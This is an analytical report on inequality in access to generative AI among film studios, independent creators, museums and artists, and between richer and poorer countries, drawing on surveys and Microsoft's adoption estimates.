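Small teams have nevertheless finished ambitious work. *Dreams of Violets* is a 75-minute docudrama by the Iranian-born brothers Ash and Pooya Koosha about the killing of protesters in Iran in January 2026. *AI is disrupting the hallowed ground of filmmaking* (Boykey Sidley, 2026) calls it the first fully AI-generated feature in the official programme of a major festival, Tribeca in New York. The brothers used no cameras, sets or actors, and worked from news reports, photographs and eyewitness accounts. A near-total communications blackout made conventional filming impossible, so a larger budget would not have solved their main problem.

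They also worked fast. The festival announced the premiere in early June, at most five months after the events. They had no cast, so they had no performers' contracts to negotiate, and two brothers can approve a scene more quickly than a company like Lionsgate, which has a chief AI officer and an AI steering committee. This speed is probably an advantage for experiments and topical films. But Netflix's 300 titles in little more than half a year suggest that large companies are not slow in general, though some of those titles may contain only a shot or two of generated material.

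Small teams still describe AI filmmaking as hard. The actor and director David Bianchi told an industry event that a clip of three minutes and 38 seconds took his company 1,200 renders, about $2,500 in credits and more than 200 hours from a team of four (Seitz, 2026, *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*). He added that nothing can replace taste. A large studio can hire people who have taste, while a small team must already have it or learn it.

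Bianchi estimated that a conventional shoot would have cost $1.5 million to $2 million. Even if his team's 200 hours cost $50 each, the clip would have come to $12,500, a saving of more than 99%. But a small company is unlikely to have spent $1.5 million on such a short clip. In *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie* (Dean, 2026), Nikola Todorovic, co-founder of Autodesk's Flow Studio, promises to cut costs by 95%. He sells the tool, so his figure is best read as advertising.

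Producers of larger projects report lower figures. CJ ENM's claim for *The House* amounts to an 80% cut, and Sarandos said that Netflix made 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage for the documentary series *The American Experiment* "twice as fast and at half the cost". These figures come from the companies rather than independent auditors, and Netflix's covers a small part of the series. If the five episodes ran 50 minutes each and every minute cost the same, halving the cost of 17 minutes would save about 3% of the total.

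### The model and what surrounds it

The main evidence that a custom model itself gives studios an advantage comes from Netflix, which spent $587 million on a tool that its competitors cannot buy. But the money also paid for the team that built the tool, and none of these companies' announcements includes a blind test of a custom model against a public one. Lionsgate had a developer, a library and exclusive use of any model trained on that library, but by June 2026 it had less to show than the Koosha brothers.

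When a developer releases a better base model, a studio with a custom model also has to fine-tune again or keep using the older version. It can reuse its labelled clips and the permissions from actors, and it still has engineers who know how to do the work. These probably give large studios a more lasting advantage than any one custom model, and independents would find them harder to copy. The exception is post-production on filmed footage, where a private tool such as InterPositive could matter a good deal, though it would have been little use to the Kooshas, who had no footage.

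Distribution may matter more than either. Netflix can release a finished series to its subscribers the same day, whereas *Dreams of Violets* depended on a festival choosing it. Some independents find an audience on their own, and at the event where Bianchi spoke, the panel said studios "can't look away" from YouTube hits.

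## How unequal is access among museums, galleries and individual artists?

Large museums probably have better access to AI than small ones, since a national museum may have hundreds of staff and its own technology department, while a village museum may have a few volunteers and one old computer. No recent survey seems to directly compare AI use in large and small institutions, but four surveys from 2026 give indirect evidence.

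The widest survey was a questionnaire from UNESCO and the International Council of Museums, open to museums of all types and sizes (ICOM, 2026). It asked about budgets, training and skill gaps, according to the Museums Association's *New global research to explore museums’ use of AI* (2026). The main results appear in blooloop's *Museums embracing AI without policies to guide its use, UNESCO-ICOM survey finds* (2026). The consultancy Capacity surveyed 214 arts organisations for *The State of AI & the Arts 2026*. They came from across North America, according to International Arts Manager's *Arts organisations using AI more but struggling to move beyond individual experimentation*. The Ontario Museum Association's *AI in Museums* (2026) had 75 responses, mostly from small and medium-sized organisations. The British charity Art Fund asked 329 museum directors about their work in general, including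 AI, for its *Museum Directors Research 2026*.

| Survey | Who answered | Results on AI | Comparison by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO–ICOM, via blooloop | More than 400 museums in 90 countries | 57% use it; 55% have no AI policy; 17% train staff in it | None reported |
| Capacity | 214 arts organisations | 59% use it more than in 2025; 51% invest nothing in it; 91% offer no structured training | None in the key findings |
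| Ontario Museum Association | 75 people at museums, archives and similar bodies | 43% do not use it and are not interested | None, but most organisations were small or medium-sized |
| Art Fund | 329 UK museum directors | 23% plan to explore it for their collections in 2026/27 | By type of museum: national museums lead |

Art Fund's survey comes closest to a comparison by size, since national museums tend to be large. But national museums made up only 5% of its sample, or about 16 museums. Of the 255 museums that answered the question about plans, 23%, or about 59, intended to explore AI. National museums may well be more likely to do so, but at least 40 or so of the 59 must have been other kinds of museum.

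The UNESCO–ICOM figure of 57% probably overstates AI use among museums in general. Museums chose whether to answer, and those already using AI had more reason to answer. The sample also averages only four or five museums per country. The most common uses were administration (70%) and communication (62%), followed by research and documentation (43%). Most of the activity was exploratory or led by individual staff, so a museum where one person drafts emails with a chatbot may be counted the same as one that has rebuilt its catalogue with AI.

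Capacity found the same pattern. Among its respondents, 69% described their use as individual experimentation, and 73% of current users relied on AI mainly for basic, one-off tasks. If half of the organisations invest nothing, many employees are presumably using free tools or paying for their own. The barriers respondents named most often were fear and mistrust (43%) and lack of training (41%), and Capacity concluded that many organisations are not struggling with access. I think that is right for chatbots. But a theatre that has never considered training its own model is unlikely to list the price of computing as a barrier, so we can learn little from the survey about access to more ambitious uses.

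### What a museum needs before AI is useful

A chatbot can help write press releases as soon as a museum signs up, but it cannot answer questions about the museum's collection until staff have prepared the records. They have to photograph the objects and record what each one is, who made it and where it came from. They also have to find out who holds the copyright, because a museum can own a painting without owning the right to reproduce it. The records then have to be stored in a system that other software can read, and someone has to check the output and keep everything running. *NEMO calls for museums to be placed at the heart of Europe’s AI policy* describes a similar list that the Network of European Museum Organisations gave the European Parliament: digitisation, metadata (the descriptions attached to each record), rights information, systems and storage.

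The Detroit Institute of Arts uses AI to connect its databases into an "institutional brain" that staff can question, according to *AI can strengthen human connections to museums, report suggests* (Ontiveros Valdes, 2026). Systems of this kind usually search the museum's records for relevant passages and add them to the question before the model answers, so if the record for a vase gives the wrong donor, the answer will too.

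Staff time is likely to cost far more than the model. In a hypothetical museum with 20,000 objects, photographing and recording each one for five minutes would take about 1,670 hours, or ten months of one person's full-time work. If a model then drafted a public description of each object for one cent, the total would be $200. Checking each draft for two minutes would take another 670 hours, or about four months. This museum would save at most $200 by using a cheaper model, but a more reliable one could save a lot of checking time.

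Many museums do not have those months. Directors told Art Fund that cataloguing stays "on the back burner", and up to a quarter of non-national museums lack the expertise for collections work. When one director joined a local-authority museum in Wales, it had a curator, an assistant curator, a collections officer and two technicians. It now has one assistant curator, who is also "half the marketing officer".

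AI could also reduce the backlog. The Cleveland Museum of Art already uses it to help describe works in its open-access collection, and a museum with thousands of undescribed objects probably has more to gain than one with a complete catalogue. A model can draft "blue-and-white vase with a chipped rim" from a photograph. The photograph doesn't show who donated the vase or when, so someone still has to look that up in the museum's records.

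### A new museum and a style guide

Refik Anadol has had about as much help as any artist working with AI. He had a residency at Google in 2016, and in 2022 the Museum of Modern Art in New York opened a digital wall in its lobby with his *Unsupervised*, which turns the museum's collection into shifting abstract images. His largest project is Dataland, a museum in Los Angeles that he founded with Efsun Erkılıç.

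*New AI museum opens in LA, reimagining future of art* (Tan, 2026) describes how Anadol's studio obtained ecological data from scientific and cultural institutions, collected more in 16 rainforests, and used the data to train its own AI system, the Large Nature Model. A small team worked on the project for three years and, by Anadol's count, wrote more than 10 million lines of code. The exhibition fills five galleries and about 2,300 square metres. Visitors wear sensors that measure heart rate and skin response, and the exhibition changes with the readings. According to blooloop's *Dataland set to open with immersive AI rainforest experience* (2026), the architecture firm Gensler and the engineering consultancy Arup helped design the building's interior and systems, and the site is part of a Frank Gehry development.

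Anadol also had cloud computing from Google and research support from the chipmaker Nvidia. He told The Art Newspaper in 2024 that "you can't do it without the support of a tech pioneer". Even with that support, Dataland opened in June 2026 rather than in 2025 as he had planned.

In a much simpler project, staff at the Frye Art Museum in Seattle wrote a guide to how the museum should sound, and they use AI to keep its communications consistent with the guide. Ontiveros Valdes reports that web traffic from repeat visitors rose by 20%, though other factors could explain the increase. A museum with two employees could quickly do the same with an ordinary chatbot subscription.

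Cuseum's *AI for Cultural Institutions* argues that free and ordinary paid plans let small museums do work they once had to hire agencies for. Cuseum sells software to museums, so it has a reason to be enthusiastic, but the Ontario survey gives some support to the claim. Respondents most often named Copilot, ChatGPT, Canva and Gemini as the AI products they used, all of which a small museum can get without a technology partner. Help for small teams with limited capacity was one of the most common benefits, and 36% of respondents chose it.

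Dataland has far more resources than the Frye, but that does not mean the Frye lacks something it needs. Even *Unsupervised* had mixed reviews. The critic Ben Davis thought it conveyed, at most, a general awe at the machine's powers of visual analysis.

### The dispute in The Art Newspaper

In May 2024 Chris Michaels argued in The Art Newspaper that cost and corporate control threatened to shut artists and museums out of the most important AI. He drew on Stanford University's 2024 AI Index report. Training a frontier model already cost more than $100 million, and closed models were outperforming open ones.

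Michaels worried mainly about artists who build their own tools. Harold Cohen wrote the painting program AARON in the late 1960s, and the best-known AI artists of the 2010s trained fairly small image models themselves. For *Zizi – Queering the Dataset*, Jake Elwes added 1,000 drag and gender-fluid faces to a set of 70,000 images used to train a model, which exposed the narrow idea of a normal face in the original set. An artist who types requests into a closed model cannot make that kind of work, because the model's developer chose the training data. Michaels compared the situation to cinema, where nobody will know what Ingmar Bergman would have made with the budget of *Ben-Hur*.

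He also worried that chatbots that summarise a museum's collection could come between the museum and its audience. His other concern was that museums have to decide whether to let developers train on their data, probably for little money, or refuse and risk being left out of chatbots' answers.

The artist Sarp Kerem Yavuz replied that September in *AI is not the enemy of the art world* (2024), calling the idea that AI is out of artists' reach "a hollow myth". He pointed out that photographers do not make their own lenses and that artists have rarely had a stake in the companies that make their materials. A professional camera kit cost $5,000 to $25,000 at the time, and a laptop that could render video often cost $3,000 to $6,000, while Midjourney, a popular image generator, charged $30 a month for unlimited images. He also did not think summaries were an existential threat, since museums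 had already survived slideshows, documentaries and YouTube.

Yavuz's prices favour AI less than they first appear to. He admits that artists who wanted to keep their images and prompts private had to pay Midjourney at least $60 a month, or $720 a year. A $5,000 camera that lasts seven years costs about $714 a year, and its owner can keep using it in months when they couldn't afford a subscription. Many artists would also need a laptop, a camera and the subscription. Still, his main point holds up well for anyone who wants to use the tools rather than build them. Even the video for the ten-minute film in the earlier example could cost as little as $420.

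Open-weight models also weaken part of Michaels's argument, since some of them now outperform well-known closed ones. An artist with 1,000 pictures can fine-tune an open-weight image model and do something close to what Elwes did. But a company will already have trained that model on data it chose. To choose a large model's training data from the start, she still needs a partner like Google, and Anadol's experience supports Michaels on this point.

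The Future Art Ecosystems team at the Serpentine gallery in London doubted that this matters to most artists. It told Michaels that models that are advanced by industry standards may not suit artists who want to use AI in a narrower and more experimental way. That seems right for much gallery art, where the artist may want a strange or crude result, but it is less convincing for an artist who wants to make a realistic film.

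The evidence since 2024 favours Michaels on control. The Museums Association's *Sector warned of ‘acute threat’ posed by AI scraping bots* (2026) reports on a white paper which found that bots are imposing substantial costs on cultural institutions. The bots copy material from websites in bulk, often to supply AI developers. A museum that has put its collection online may therefore pay for extra server capacity because companies are copying it. A large museum can ask its own engineers to block the traffic, while a small one may have to accept a slow website or take some of its collection offline. Yavuz's comparison with cameras does not cover this, because lens makers do not copy their customers' photographs at the customers' expense.

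### Do artists want the tools?

Surveys of artists provide little evidence on whether price keeps them from using AI tools. *Exploring the Impact of AI-generated Image Tools on Professional and Non-professional Users* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 380 people, of whom 173 called themselves artists, designers, filmmakers or art and design students. About 59% of that group had used an AI image tool. Among those users, 30% were dissatisfied with the price, fewer than the 46% who were dissatisfied with image quality. But the survey asked this only of people who had used the tools, so it missed anyone who had avoided them because of the cost. The sample was also young, with 71% of all participants aged 26 or under.

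In 2024, the same survey found that 36% of the professionals and students had not used AI tools but were willing to start, while 12% refused to use them. The willing group could include people who lacked money, time or training, as well as people who had not got round to it.

Two years later, artists with commercial galleries seem to use AI much less. The online art marketplace Artsy surveyed galleries, and Saraswati Art Gallery and Store (2026) reposted the results. In 61% of the galleries, none of the artists used AI in their art, as far as the gallery knew. The share of artists who use it could be lower than the remaining 39% suggests. If each of those other galleries represented 20 artists and two of them used AI, only about 4% of all the artists would be users. (Some artists may also use it without telling their gallery.)

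Artists have a commercial reason to avoid AI, and those whose buyers dislike it lose little by not having a subscription. In the same survey, 41% of galleries said AI rarely came up in conversations with collectors, and 16% said collectors actively avoided work made with its help. Another 15% had seen some curiosity, which did not necessarily lead to sales.

Museums face similar pressure from visitors. In a January survey of 2,045 American adults by the American Alliance of Museums, more than 70% opposed the use of AI in exhibitions, Ontiveros Valdes reports, and the British Museum drew a backlash the same month when it posted AI-generated images on Instagram. One respondent in the American Alliance of Museums' *AI in Museums and Community Trust* (2026) says, "AI is theft." Wealthy museums are not exempt from this reaction, and famous ones may attract more of it.

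Some people who work in museums refuse on principle too. The 43% of Ontario respondents who were not using AI had chosen the answer "Not using and not interested", which is different from being unable to afford it. Accuracy worried 92% of respondents, copyright 84% and environmental impact about 75%. One threatened to leave the association if it began to offer training in generative AI. Capacity counted 10% of its respondents as actively resistant. *AI Usage and Opinions in Museums*, a 2026 thesis from the University of Washington, found that museum staff tend either to refuse AI or to use it often. If that is true more widely, average rates of use hide this split, and cheaper tools would do little to change the minds of those who refuse.

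But refusal and lack of resources can overlap. One Ontario respondent argued that checking a model's writing would require the same research as doing the work without it. A museum with a specialist on each subject can check a draft quickly, while a museum without one either accepts the risk of errors or declines to use AI. Half of the Ontario respondents also reported low comfort with AI tools, and training might change some of their minds about using them. A good survey would distinguish refusal from lack of resources by asking non-users whether they would start if the tool were free and someone taught them to use it.

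### Shared services and grants

Small museums could in principle share systems and staff that they cannot afford alone. If a collections system and a technician cost £60,000 a year, 50 museums could share them for £1,200 each. A shared service could also clear rights and block scraping bots for all of them.

There is little evidence yet that this works for AI. Il Sole 24 Ore reports slow progress in Italian museums, even though money from the national recovery plan could have brought "a leap forward". The researchers it cites expect shared data systems to let institutions exchange information and analyse it together. In Britain, the Arts and Humanities Research Council has funded two multi-year AI programmes and a set of one-year projects, largely for research, networks and policy rather than tools that a small museum could use. The Serpentine has designed a "data trust", in which an outside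 trustee would manage the use of artists' data for AI. None of these efforts has published figures for how many small institutions gained a tool or saved staff time.

Grants for the groundwork are small. Art Fund spent £1.3 million on collections work, both digital and non-digital, in the final round of its Reimagine programme, and calls this a fraction of what museums need. If the money were divided equally among the more than 1,000 museums in its network, each would get less than £1,300. At £15 an hour, that would pay for about 87 hours of work, enough for roughly 1,000 of the 20,000 objects in the earlier example.

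Larger sums may not reach the museums with the fewest staff. A British tax relief for exhibitions brings many museums significant money, and 42% of those in Art Fund's survey had claimed it since 2024. But hardly any local-authority museums had, because of the setup required. A long application form could easily keep understaffed museums from getting an AI grant in the same way.

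## How far apart are countries in their use of generative AI?

Surveys of the arts, such as the UNESCO–ICOM one, rarely reach enough people in each country to compare countries. The best comparison is Microsoft's, which covers AI use for any purpose among people of working age. Its September 2026 edition includes 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

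### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. According to its report *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the company starts with anonymised usage data from its own products, collected largely from Windows computers. It then adjusts the data for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, Internet access and population.

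The adjustments matter most where few people own a computer. Suppose 40% of a country's Windows users use AI, and half of its working-age population is online. If everyone online used AI at the same rate as the Windows users, the adoption rate would be 20%. But if two-thirds of the people online had only a phone, and 25% of them used AI, the true rate would be 15%. Microsoft's calculation is more detailed than this, but it still relies on assumptions about people who never use a Windows computer. Its estimate could be too high, because computer owners in poor countries are probably richer and better educated than their neighbours. It could also be too low, because Microsoft could easily miss people who use a chatbot inside a messaging app.

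The table shows the averages for the Global North and the Global South. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from RYT9's Thai news summary, *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). The North consists of rich industrial economies, including Japan, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. The South includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

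| Period | North | South | World | Point gap | Ratio gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 2.08 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 2.09 |

The adoption gap between the North and the South has widened in every period in percentage points, but the ratio between their adoption rates has hardly changed. Microsoft wrote that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South in the second half of 2025, which is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0). Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South. In the latest quarter, this relative growth was about 5% in both.

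The last column gives the odds ratio, which compares the number of users per non-user in the two groups. If both groups were heading for 100% along the same S-curve, a fixed time apart, this ratio would stay constant, as it does at 7.4 in the earlier full-ceiling example. The actual ratio rose from 1.97 to 2.09, so the South has fallen slightly further behind than a fixed delay would imply. But the change is small, and most of it came when Microsoft switched from measuring use over half-years to measuring it over quarters. A shorter period leaves out more occasional users, and if those are more common in the South, the switch alone could have raised the ratio.

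The series is too short to measure the time lag directly, because the North was already well above 16.2% when the series began. If the South keeps adding percentage points at its recent pace, it will reach the North's early-2025 level in the autumn of 2028, about three and a half years after the North did. If it instead keeps growing at the same percentage rate, the lag will be about three years. The world average implies that the North has only about a fifth of the working-age population, so roughly two-thirds of generative AI users already live in the South.

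### Countries that do not fit their income

Individual countries differ much more than the two averages do. In Microsoft's table for the second half of 2025, adoption ranged from 5.1% in Cambodia to 64.0% in the United Arab Emirates, more than 12 times as high. The next table extends the figures for seven economies into 2026. The latest figures for South Korea, the United States and Japan come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and those for the other four come from RYT9.

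| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Points gained | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 73.3% | 13.9 | 23% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 64.3% | 5.7 | 10% |
| France | 40.9% | 49.6% | 8.7 | 21% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 40.6% | 14.7 | 57% |
| United States | 26.3% | 33.0% | 6.7 | 25% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 24.7% | 8.0 | 48% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 13.4% | 4.3 | 47% |

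(IT之家 gives 70.1% for the Emirates, but that was the figure for the first quarter. البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) agrees with RYT9.)

Whether Thailand is catching up with France or falling behind depends on the measure. The gap between them grew from 31.8 to 36.2 percentage points, but the ratio of the French rate to the Thai rate fell from 4.5 to 3.7.

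Richer countries generally use AI more, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap widens sharply below a GDP of $20,000 per person. But there are many exceptions. In the second half of 2025, usage rates in Jordan (27.0%) and Costa Rica (26.5%) were close to the rate in the United States (28.3%), and rates in Vietnam (23.5%) and South Africa (21.1%) were higher than in Japan and Greece (both 19.1%).

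The United States is the most surprising case because it leads in developing frontier models but ranked only 21st in use in the second quarter of 2026. GeekWire reports that American use is about 13 points below the trend for the country's income, the largest shortfall of any wealthy country, even though Americans can get the same tools as everyone else, usually for free. GeekWire's ranking matches Microsoft's for late 2025, so its figures probably come from the same data and are not independent confirmation.

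Microsoft attributes the Emirates' lead to an early start and public trust. The government appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and in a 2025 survey about 67% of people there trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But Microsoft adds that trust in Western Europe averages about the same as in the United States, and Ireland, France and Norway all have adoption rates of nearly 50%, so trust can't explain much of the difference between those countries and the United States. People may also come to trust AI because they use it.

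A country's adoption rate is a poor guide to what its professionals can do with AI. The United States has a lower adoption rate than Spain, yet Lionsgate and Netflix, both based there, have obtained custom models or private tools.

### Shared estimates and missing users

Many poor countries have identical figures in Microsoft's 2025 table, presumably because Microsoft used regional estimates where it had too little data. Nigeria, Niger, Ghana and nine other West African countries all have rates of 8.7% in the first half of the year and 9.3% in the second. Eight countries from Sudan to Tanzania share another pair of figures, five in Central Africa share a third, and Angola, Madagascar, Malawi and Mozambique share a fourth. The table therefore cannot show whether Nigeria, which has one of the world's busiest film industries, uses AI more than Niger. It is also weak evidence about Malawi in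 particular, although Microsoft names Malawi as an example of a country where language holds back adoption.

China is a bigger problem for the averages. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft does detect some use of Chinese services. It estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a free chatbot and open-weight models, has 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. But these market shares cover only the users Microsoft can detect, and may leave out many people who use Chinese apps on their phones.

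China has somewhat less than a quarter of the Global South's working-age population. If its true adoption rate were 10 percentage points higher than Microsoft's estimate (16.3% in late 2025), the Southern average would rise by a little over 2 points and the latest gap would shrink from 12.6 points to about 10. The gap would still have widened since early 2025. To cancel that widening, the undercount in China would need to have grown by about 12 points in little more than a year. This is possible, since adoption in South Korea rose by more than that, but it would be a very large error.

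Low adoption is less widespread in the Global South than some summaries suggest. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adoption is likely below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Microsoft's figures for late 2025 support this for much of Africa, but in Latin America and the Caribbean only six of the economies listed were below 10%, and four of those shared one estimate. Brazil was at 17.1%, Mexico at 17.8% and Colombia at 22.0%.

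### Other ways of counting

Microsoft counts the people who use AI, so someone who asks a free chatbot one question counts the same as someone who uses AI all day. Liu and Wang's *Who on Earth is using generative AI?*, a World Bank analysis of web traffic, counts visits instead. Daepp and Slaughter cite its finding that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. Those countries have roughly 9% of the world's people, so their visits per person were at most about a ninth of the world average.

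That gap is much wider than the one Microsoft estimated. In early 2025, Microsoft's estimates for low-income countries such as Ethiopia, Uganda and Mali were about half the world average. Some of the difference may be due to growth in the year between the two measurements, or to Microsoft's reliance on data from computer owners. But both estimates could be roughly right if a typical user in a poor country uses AI much less often than one in a rich country. Web traffic data also leave out people who use an app and programs that call a model through an API.

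AI developers can count their own users, including those on phones. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found the highest rates of use in high-income countries, but Daepp and Slaughter write that it also showed use expanding dramatically in lower- and middle-income countries over the previous year. The gap in percentage points can still widen during such growth, as the figures for Thailand and France show.

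The two sources still do not fully agree. If use of all AI products had grown the way ChatGPT did, the ratio gap in Microsoft's data should have fallen, but it did not. One possible reason is that much of the growth OpenAI measured probably came before Microsoft's series began. Microsoft may also have missed new users on phones. A third possibility is that ChatGPT spread in poorer countries while people in richer ones took up its competitors, but one company's records cannot show whether this happened.

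The Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the chatbot Claude by work task, has the same limitation. Daepp and Slaughter also cite its 2025 report on geography (Appel and colleagues) for considerable growth in low- and middle-income countries. But they note that people most often use Claude for programming, so its figures for each country partly reflect where programmers work. A country with many illustrators who use other tools could rank low.

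In all of these sources, people in richer countries use AI more. The sources differ on whether the gap is closing mainly because some measure percent growth and others use percentage points, although the growth of ChatGPT may be a real exception to Microsoft's pattern. As the earlier example of two S-curves showed, poorer countries can still catch up fully later even if the gap in percentage points is widening now.

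### What people use it for

Daepp and Slaughter give the most detail on how uses differ by country. They sampled 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024, taking up to 250 users per country and 20 conversations per user. A language model summarised each user's conversations, then used the summary to sort each conversation into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure. The model agreed with one of the two human reviewers 73.8% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with each other 69.8% of the time, so the model's sorting was about as reliable as a person's.

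In two-thirds of the countries, most users talked to the chatbot mainly about schoolwork. This use was more common in poorer countries (its rank correlation with national income was −0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1), while leisure use was more common in richer ones (0.69). Paid work was also somewhat more common in poorer countries (−0.38), which is harder to explain if the users there were simply students.

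Price may be part of the explanation. Daepp and Slaughter suggest that people in rich countries may have used subscription services for work and the free chatbot for leisure, while people in poorer countries were less able or willing to pay. If so, the figures would understate professional use in rich countries. Needs may also differ. Daepp and Slaughter cite a 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, in which people in lower-income regions were more likely to imagine using AI for business and learning, while people in wealthier countries were more likely to imagine using it to manage their lives and change themselves.

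In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of the population who know English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally lower. African languages were almost absent from the conversations. The models of 2024 handled many languages poorly, so some users in Asia and Africa may have switched to English to get better answers, and people who knew no English may have given up or never started.

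None of this shows how much people in each country use AI for art. Daepp and Slaughter's categories describe why someone used the chatbot, not what they made. A film student's storyboard would count as schooling, an animator's as paid work and a fan's comic as leisure. Leisure also includes socialising, games and casual learning, so its larger share in rich countries does not mean people there make more art with AI.

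The closest thing to national evidence on creative use comes from South Korea. In April 2025, pictures made with ChatGPT in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread across Korean social media. Microsoft says the craze introduced millions of people to AI and that many went on to use it for other things. It gives three reasons for the country's rapid growth in AI use: the craze, government policy and better performance in Korean. The policies it describes date from July to November, so they can hardly explain much of the growth in those months. The effects of the other two are difficult to separate, because the model that made the pictures was also the first to work well in Korean. Microsoft's count of users doesn't distinguish someone who made a single Ghibli-style picture for free from the artists who spent sixteen months on *Raphael*.

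## What keeps creators and firms in poorer countries from the best tools?

Much of the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South arises because fewer people in the South have what they need to use AI tools. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares AI adoption in early 2026 with the shares of people who have electricity, who use the Internet, and who use it with basic information and data skills. The last three columns of the table divide the adoption rates by those shares, assuming that every AI user belongs to all three groups.

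| Group | Share of people, North | Share of people, South | AI use in the group, North | AI use in the group, South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.8 |
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 28.0% | 17.3% | 1.6 |
| Uses the Internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 30.5% | 23.4% | 1.3 |
| Uses it with basic skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 39.2% | 32.0% | 1.2 |

Among people who are online, the rate of AI use in the North is only 1.3 times that in the South. If the South had the same share of people online as the North, and the newcomers used AI at the same rate as those already connected, about 21% of its people would use AI instead of 15.4%, closing almost half the gap. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer. The figures also mix adoption among working-age people with shares of whole populations. Still, in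 *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the level of AI use among connected people in lower-income countries as a sign of "substantial latent demand".

### Power, data and a computer

Running an open-weight model at home avoids API fees but needs more reliable power than renting a model does. Even households with electricity can lose it for several hours a day. A filmmaker who rents a model loses little in a power cut, because the data centre keeps rendering. If she runs the model on her own graphics card, the job stops and she may have to start again. A battery would help, but running a 500-watt computer for eight hours takes 4 kilowatt-hours, roughly 200 times what a phone battery holds.

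Renting requires a better connection. Video at 10 megabits per second comes to 75 megabytes a minute, so the 200 minutes generated for the earlier ten-minute film would total 15 gigabytes and take almost seven hours to download on a steady 5-megabit connection. At a hypothetical $1 per gigabyte, the data would cost $15, which is little compared with the $420 for the cheapest model in the earlier table but almost a fifth of a month's income for someone who earns $80 a month.

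A phone is enough to use a chatbot, and Microsoft partly attributes the fast growth of AI use in Asia to widespread smartphone ownership. But cutting a film from 200 minutes of clips is much easier on a computer with a large screen and plenty of storage. Someone who has only a phone may therefore count as an AI user in the statistics but be unable to do professional work with the tools.

### Paying for a service, and being allowed to

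Subscriptions to foreign AI services usually require a bank card that works abroad. Many people in East Africa keep their money in mobile-money accounts instead, which they manage by phone. According to Microsoft, DeepSeek's free chatbot spread in Africa partly because people could use it without a credit card. Even creators who have a card pay more when they earn in local currency and that currency falls against the dollar.

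Ugandan filmmakers had a similar problem selling films online. In 2019 they approached the phone company MTN Uganda because the country had no central platform for local films, according to UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026), a survey of cultural policy that draws on reports from more than 120 countries. MTN and Pearlwood, a consortium of film organisations, launched Kibanda Xpress in 2021. Viewers could pay with mobile money, and MTN covered marketing, which traditionally takes a large part of a film's distribution budget. An AI developer could make the same kind of arrangement with a phone company.

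Price is a larger obstacle, since most API prices are the same in dollars everywhere. AI developers can more easily cut the price of a subscription in one country, because they can tie it to a local phone number or payment method. A cheap API account would be easier to resell abroad. OpenAI addressed both price and payment for its chatbot in India in August 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Go at 399 rupees (under $5) a month and accepted UPI, the country's instant bank-payment system.

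In some countries, price hardly matters because the service isn't sold there. Microsoft reports that DeepSeek grew fast in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services are restricted or access to foreign technology is limited. A studio in Minsk can still run an open-weight model on its own hardware.

Distance from data centres is a minor obstacle for film-makers. The United States and China host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Microsoft. Nairobi is about 12,000 kilometres from Virginia, which has many data centres, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes at least 0.12 seconds to make the round trip. A film-maker waiting several minutes for a clip would not notice that delay, but a game developer whose characters talk to players in real time might.

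### Models that work badly in the local language

Language models learn from text, and nearly half of all web content is in English, the first language of about 5% of the world's people. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tried to measure how much this imbalance holds back AI adoption. They call a language low-resource if very little text in it is available for training. Chichewa, which is widely spoken in Malawi, is low-resource, Korean is in between, and Japanese is high-resource.

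The researchers, all at Microsoft, grouped countries by dominant language and compared the company's estimates of AI adoption. In 2025, 9.9% of people used AI in countries where a low-resource language dominates, against 21.3% elsewhere. Many countries in the first group are also poor, so the raw gap exaggerates the effect of language. To account for this, the researchers gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource group in income per person, electricity, internet use and age structure, and also adjusted for these factors in a regression.

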